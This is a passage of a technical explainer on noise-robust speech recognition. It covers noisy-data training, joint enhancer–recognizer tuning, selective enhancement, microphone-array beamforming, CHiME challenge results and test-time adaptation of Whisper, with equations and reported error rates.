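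A front-end that uses video to clean the sound can fail under the same conditions. Maharana and colleagues applied their corruptions to music recordings and ran DAVIS, a model that uses video to separate instruments. Its average signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 11.68 dB on clean recordings to 0.18 dB on the corrupted ones, where the error has almost as much power as the music.

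## Robust training, joint tuning, microphone arrays and adaptation

A fixed enhancer trained separately from the recognizer is only one way to deal with noise. Developers can also train the recognizer on noisy speech, tune both models together, enhance only some recordings, record with several microphones, or adapt the recognizer to each recording as it arrives.

### Training on noisy recordings

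Developers can make noisy training data from transcribed clean speech by applying the signal model from the first section. They convolve each utterance with a room impulse response and add noise at a random signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The words stay the same, so the noisy version needs no new transcript.

The room responses can be simulated or measured in real rooms. *NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (2024) describes a competition in transcribing office meetings, whose organizers played frequency sweeps through a loudspeaker in every conference room and recorded them with several devices. *Summary of the NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (Abramovski, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers used 15,000 measured responses to build 1,000 hours of simulated training data.

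In *Dual Application of Speech Enhancement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), Pandey, Liu and colleagues added noise at 0 to 25 dB to half of the utterances used to train a transducer on 2,000 hours of social media videos. Word error rate (WER) fell from 19.4% to 18.6% on noisy videos and from 14.8% to 14.1% on clean ones. The gain was modest, perhaps because the original videos already contained background noise.

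They got more from the same idea by giving the recognizer two versions of each utterance, y₁ and y₂, and penalizing any difference between its outputs:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = D\big(P(w\mid y_1)\,\Vert\,P(w\mid y_2)\big) + D\big(P(w\mid y_2)\,\Vert\,P(w\mid y_1)\big)$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The versions included speech with added noise and speech processed by an enhancer, so the recognizer also learned to handle the enhancer's artifacts. WER fell to 17.4% on noisy videos and 13.0% on clean ones. The recognizer did not need an enhancer after training.

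Training on much larger and more varied data can help far more. In *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?*, replacing log-Mel features with WavLM features lowered WER on real CHiME-4 recordings from 16.4% to 4.8% without enhancement. WavLM is also a large network, so its varied training data does not explain the whole gain.

The weakness of this approach is noise that the training data lack. If π_k is the share of training examples with noise type k, and L_k is the average loss on them, training minimizes

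$$\sum_k \pi_k L_k$$

A recognizer can handle a noise type missing from its training data only if that noise resembles something in the data. As the second section described, models trained with white noise did clearly worse in real environments than models trained with real noise. Pandey and colleagues did not leave any noise type out of training to test this.

Simulated rooms may leave a similar gap. *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-8 NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for diarization, the task of determining who speaks when. A model trained on simulated data had an error rate of 21.51%, and adding real meetings to its training data lowered this to 16.52%. But the real meetings came from the same collection as the test meetings, so they also matched the test's devices and style of conversation.

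### Joint tuning

Joint tuning trains the enhancer partly on the recognizer's mistakes. With θ_E for the enhancer's parameters and θ_R for the recognizer's, the combined loss is

$$L(\theta_E,\theta_R) = L_{\text{enh}}\big(s,\ \hat s(\theta_E)\big) + L_{\text{rec}}\big(w,\ \hat s(\theta_E),\ \theta_R\big)$$

The enhancement loss compares the enhancer's output ŝ with the clean speech s, and the recognition loss measures how improbable the correct transcript w is, given ŝ. Developers can update the enhancer, the recognizer or both. The recognition loss needs only a transcript, so they can also train on real recordings that have no clean original.

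The recognition loss affects the enhancer through the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial \theta_E} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial \hat s}\,\frac{\partial \hat s}{\partial \theta_E}$$

The factor ∂L_rec/∂ŝ is large wherever a small change in the audio would change the recognized words. Deleting the faint "t" of "can't" barely affects a squared-error loss but makes the correct transcript much less probable. Joint tuning therefore pushes the enhancer to keep that sound. This would explain why joint tuning on CHiME-4 left more noise but fewer artifacts in the signal.

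Pandey and colleagues compared several ways of combining an enhancer with their recognizer:

| System | Enhancer needed in use | WER, clean videos (%) | WER, noisy videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recognizer | No | 14.8 | 19.4 |
| Larger recognizer | No | 14.1 | 18.6 |
| Recognizer trained with noise, enhanced speech and the consistency loss | No | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| Recognizer trained from scratch on enhanced speech | Yes | 15.0 | 19.9 |
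| Original recognizer retrained on enhanced speech | Yes | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Retrained recognizer and enhancer tuned together | Yes | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Enhancer and the best training methods combined | Yes | 12.6 | 17.1 |

Tuning the enhancer and recognizer together lowered WER on noisy videos from 18.8% to 18.0%. A larger recognizer with about as many parameters as the two combined reached 18.6%, so size alone accounts for about a quarter of the gain over the original recognizer. The enhancer had also been trained on 1,000 hours of separate audio, and no comparison isolates the effect of that extra data.

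Improving the recognizer's training alone worked better than joint tuning, and adding a front-end to the better-trained recognizer lowered WER only from 17.4% to 17.1%. A developer who can retrain the recognizer may not find that gain worth running a second network on every recording.

Joint tuning also makes the models depend on each other. In the one-number example from the third section, retraining moved the classifier's boundary to suit its front-end. Removing the front-end later leaves the boundary in the wrong place and raises the error from 2.3% to 42%.

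Replacing an enhancer with a better one could have the same effect, because the new enhancer's errors differ from those the recognizer learned to handle. An enhancer tuned for one recognizer may also work poorly with another. Neither Pandey and colleagues nor the CHiME-4 study tested such a replacement, so the size of any loss is unknown. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* points out the cost of training and maintaining separate versions for different applications.

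### Choosing between raw and enhanced audio

A system can leave both models unchanged and enhance only the recordings that would benefit. In Huo and colleagues' test, using each utterance's transcript to choose the best mask strength would have prevented about a third of Whisper's remaining errors, but a system in use has to choose without a transcript.

A system can estimate the SNR by comparing the energy during speech with the energy in the pauses. If the energy during speech is 11 times as high, speech accounts for 10 parts and noise for 1, which gives 10 dB. The system could then enhance only recordings whose SNR is below some threshold. This takes almost no computation, but the estimate fails when a second person talks during the pauses, and it ignores reverberation. The best threshold also depends on the recognizer, so someone has to set it using transcribed recordings.

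The type of interference can matter more than its level. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* describes earlier systems that gave the recognizer enhanced audio only when they detected overlapping speech. Their developers expected the recognizer to handle ordinary noise without enhancement.

The recognizer's confidence can also guide the choice, as in the method of Li and colleagues, but this requires transcribing both versions. A selector can help without being very accurate. Suppose that in 100 utterances, enhancement would remove two errors from each of 30 and add one error to each of the other 70. Enhancing everything adds 10 errors overall. A selector that makes the right choice 80% of the time in both groups removes 48 errors and adds 14, a net gain of 34. A selector that is right half the time adds 5 errors overall, and the break-even accuracy is about 54%. Selecting by Parakeet's confidence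 gave the right choice for about 78% of the CHiME-4 utterances where the choice mattered.

Pandey and colleagues instead trained a small network to mix the recognizer's input features, giving each cell its own weight p:

$$\bar a(f,t) = p(f,t)\,a(f,t) + \big(1-p(f,t)\big)\,\hat a(f,t)$$

Here a is the feature from the raw audio and â is the feature from the enhanced audio. The weights were trained on the recognizer's loss. Adding this network to the jointly tuned pair lowered WER from 13.5% to 13.4% on clean videos and left it at 18.0% on noisy ones. Joint tuning had probably already removed most of the artifacts that mixing could have diluted.

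### Two microphones and a delay

A second microphone provides information that a single recording lacks: the direction of each sound. Suppose two microphones are 8.6 centimetres apart, in line with the doctor. The doctor's voice then reaches the second microphone 0.25 milliseconds after the first, which is 4 samples at 16,000 samples per second:

$$y_1(t) = s(t) + n_1(t), \qquad y_2(t) = s(t-4) + n_2(t)$$

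A delay-and-sum beamformer shifts the second recording back by 4 samples and averages the two:

$$z(t) = \tfrac12\big[y_1(t) + y_2(t+4)\big] = s(t) + \tfrac12\big[n_1(t) + n_2(t+4)\big]$$

Averaging time-aligned signals from two microphones keeps the speech at full strength. If the noise at the two microphones is independent and equally strong, averaging also halves the noise power, which raises the SNR by 3 dB. Seven microphones would raise it by 8.5 dB.

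For noise from a single source, the reduction depends on frequency. If the ventilation hum comes from the opposite direction, it reaches the second microphone 4 samples early, so the shift leaves its two copies 8 samples apart. They cancel at 1,000 Hz, where 8 samples are half a cycle. At 100 Hz, however, the hum keeps 99% of its amplitude, so a small array that only averages its microphone signals does little against a low hum.

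The array can instead cancel the hum by delaying the second recording and subtracting it:

$$y_1(t) - y_2(t-4) = s(t) - s(t-8)$$

The subtraction removes the hum completely, which a mask cannot do in a cell that also contains speech. But the subtraction also weakens low-frequency speech, leaving less than a third of its amplitude at 100 Hz.

The minimum-variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer avoids this damage. For each frequency, it finds the weights a that let the least noise through while keeping the speech unchanged:

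$$\min_a\ a^{H}\Phi a \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{H}h = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\Phi^{-1}h}{h^{H}\Phi^{-1}h}$$

The vector h describes the strength and delay of the speech at each microphone. The matrix Φ describes the noise power at each microphone and the correlation of the noise between microphones.

### Why a spatial filter adds fewer artifacts

The output s(t) − s(t − 8) combines the speech with a delayed copy of itself, so it contains no artifact as the fourth section defined the term. More generally, if the speech reaches microphone m through the response h_m and the noise through g_m, a set of fixed filters a_m gives

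$$z = \sum_m a_m * y_m = \Big(\sum_m a_m * h_m\Big) * s + \Big(\sum_m a_m * g_m\Big) * n$$

The output of fixed filters is filtered speech plus filtered noise. It contains no artifacts if the combined filters fit within the 32 milliseconds that the measurement allows. A mask is not a fixed filter, so its output usually contains artifacts.

Real beamformers are less perfect because they update their filters when people move, and because room echoes last longer than 32 milliseconds. An error in h can also make the beamformer cancel part of the voice. The measurement would count this as filtering, not as an artifact, but the recognizer still wouldn't receive that part of the voice.

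Array systems often use masks too, but for a different purpose. Niu and colleagues' single-channel system multiplies the recording by a mask that a network estimates. In one version of their multi-channel system, the mask guides an MVDR beamformer by indicating which cells belong to which voice. Mask errors then make the spatial filter less accurate but do not directly delete cells from the speech.

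### Results from the CHiME challenges

The CHiME challenges have tested microphone arrays on real conversations. Their current score, time-constrained minimum-permutation WER (tcpWER), also penalizes words that a system assigns to the wrong speaker or time. A word assigned to the wrong speaker counts as two errors, a deletion and an insertion.

On a development set of NOTSOFAR-1 meetings, Niu and colleagues' system had a tcpWER of 22.99% on the single-channel track and 14.27% on the multi-channel track. *CHiME 2024* lists 28.58% and 21.42% for another team, NPU-TEA. The multi-channel error rates are 38% and 25% lower in relative terms, much larger reductions than most single-channel front-ends achieve with a strong recognizer.

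Part of Niu and colleagues' gain could come from averaging more models in the multi-channel system, but that system still reached 14.55% when both tracks averaged three versions of Whisper. *NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* also explains that the single-channel devices typically have their own arrays and combine the microphones internally, so the comparison is not between one microphone and seven.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 systems from two challenges that required one system to handle several kinds of room and array. Every team relied on guided source separation, which needs no training data of its own. It takes the speaking times from a diarization system, fits a statistical model to each utterance to estimate which time-frequency cells belong to which speaker, and then computes a beamformer. Because it adapts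 to each recording, it avoids the distribution shift that affects trained enhancers.

Neural networks added little to this method. The team STCON refined the method's output with a neural speech extractor, which helped only after the team tuned it on the recognizer's loss. STCON also tried a separation network that did not use speaking times, but found that this network confused speakers in noisy, fast-changing conversations.

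Guided source separation fails when diarization fails. Across the teams' best systems, diarization error and tcpWER had a correlation of 0.93. One STCON system did best among that year's entries on CHiME-6, a set of dinner party recordings, but its diarization overestimated the number of speakers in two-person interviews. Even the best systems had a tcpWER above 30% on CHiME-6. They also needed a lot of computing. NTT's small version, one of the most efficient entries, took 2.46 seconds to process one second of audio.

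Cornell and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarize the NOTSOFAR-1 transcripts. Summaries from systems with a tcpWER above 50% received roughly the same automatic ratings as those from the best system, which had a tcpWER of about 11%. Ratings fell noticeably only when the researchers deleted half the words at random. The language model may have recovered the main points despite the errors, but a good summary doesn't mean that the transcript is accurate.

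Conversations with many speakers remain difficult in 2026. In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), several systems did relatively well on two-person conversations recorded with smart glasses. Meetings with three to eight people, which averaged 19 minutes and had up to 45% overlapping speech, were much harder. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026) tested enhancement for people with hearing loss in a simulated cafeteria. Its top systems made speech substantially easier to understand than the baseline system, but this comparison does not show how much they improved on unprocessed sound.

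### Adapting to each recording

The previous section described test-time adaptation for sound and video classifiers. In *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Whisper. For each utterance, their software generates 16 candidate transcripts, measures how uncertain Whisper is about them, and reduces that uncertainty by adjusting only the layer-normalization parameters, which rescale values inside the network. It repeats this ten times, transcribes the utterance, and restores the original parameters.

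The measure of uncertainty is entropy, added up over the steps of a transcript w:

$$H(w) = -\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid w_{<t},y)\,\log p(v\mid w_{<t},y)$$

where v runs over all possible next pieces of text. If only two words are possible, with probabilities of 67% and 33%, the entropy of that step is 0.64. With 95% and 5%, it is 0.20.

Earlier methods generated a single transcript and lowered its entropy. Huang and colleagues showed that this leaves out part of the correct gradient, because changing the parameters also changes which transcripts the model produces. Their loss is

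$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i |w_i|}\sum_i\Big[A_i\log p(w_i\mid y) + H(w_i)\Big]$$

Here |w_i| is the length of candidate i, and A_i is its entropy minus the average entropy of the other candidates. Minimizing the term with A_i makes the more uncertain candidates less likely. The table gives results for the small "base" version of Whisper.

| Test set | No adaptation, WER (%) | Earlier method (%) | New loss, 16 best candidates (%) |
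|---|---|---|---|
| English with ten kinds of noise at 10 dB | 22.53 | 21.91 | 19.15 |
| Non-native English accents | 19.35 | 18.77 | 16.21 |
| Seven other languages | 24.58 | 24.08 | 22.63 |

The new method found its candidates by beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts at each step. Beam search alone explains much of the gain. With Gaussian noise, beam search without adaptation lowered WER from 27.37% to 24.72%, and adaptation reached 23.16%. In Polish, beam search alone had a lower WER than adaptation (22.08% compared with 23.20%).

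Adaptation helped large and small models about equally. With Gaussian noise, it removed 11% to 12% of the errors of Whisper's tiny, small and large versions. But in Shen and colleagues' test of a front-end, the tiny version gained about four times as much as the larger ones. Adaptation may therefore be more useful than a front-end for a recognizer that is already strong.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

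Entropy does not depend on which word is correct. Suppose the recognizer gives "can" a probability p and "can't" the rest, and let a = log(p/(1 − p)). A step of size η that lowers the entropy changes a to

$$a + \eta\,a\,p(1-p)$$

If "can" is more probable than "can't", a is positive and increases. With η = 4, the probability of "can" rises from 67% to 79%, then 90%, then 95%. This happens even if the doctor said "can't", and the confidence score is then too high to flag the word for checking.

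Adaptation could never correct an error in this example, but it can in a real recognizer because the words share parameters. Adapting to the clear words in an utterance may adjust the network to the speaker or the noise, which can change its choice for an unclear word. If most of the confident words are wrong, the same process can make the rest worse. The earlier method raised WER for Spanish accents from 18.31% to 19.47%, though Huang and colleagues do not establish why.

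One safeguard is to ignore uncertain words during adaptation. *SLM-TTA* (2025) adapts speech models built on language models. Without a confidence threshold, recognition error fell from 5.83% to 5.23%, then rose to 5.49% as adaptation continued. With a threshold of 0.8, it fell steadily to 4.99%. But a threshold cannot exclude errors that the model makes with high confidence, and Huo, Zhang and Tang found such errors to be common in very loud noise.

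Restoring the parameters after each utterance limits the damage to that utterance. If a system keeps its changes, an early error can affect all later utterances, and the model may eventually give nearly the same output for every input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists a method designed to prevent this collapse in speech recognition. Adaptation is also risky on recordings without speech, where it could make Whisper more confident in an invented "thank you". Huang and colleagues tested only recordings of speech.

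The survey also notes that most speech methods compute gradients through the encoder, which takes a lot of memory in large models. Some CHiME teams tried a related technique in which the recognizer trains on its own transcripts as if they were correct. Cornell and colleagues report that it required significant computation for small gains, and NTT dropped it from its next entry.

### What each approach needs

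| Approach | Labels | Access to model parameters | Microphones | Extra computing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy speech | Many transcripts | Recognizer | One | None |
| Joint tuning | Transcripts, plus clean speech for the enhancement loss | Enhancer, recognizer or both | One | Enhancer |
| Selective enhancement | A few transcripts to set the rule | None | One | Enhancer, sometimes a second transcription |
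| Guided source separation | None for the separation itself | None | Two or more | Diarization and spatial filter |
| Test-time adaptation | None, except to choose the settings | Recognizer | One | Repeated transcription and gradient steps |

A clinic that buys transcription as an online service usually has no access to the model's parameters, but it can choose its microphones and decide which recordings to enhance. A company that runs its own recognizer can train it on recordings from its customers' rooms. This covers accents and drug names as well as noise, and adds no computation when the recognizer runs. Test-time adaptation has to run each utterance through the recognizer many times, so it is better suited to recordings that can be processed later than to live captions.

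An array helps only if the software receives a separate signal from each microphone. Many meeting devices combine the signals internally and output a single channel, which loses the delays between microphones. A buyer should check that the device can record the raw channels.
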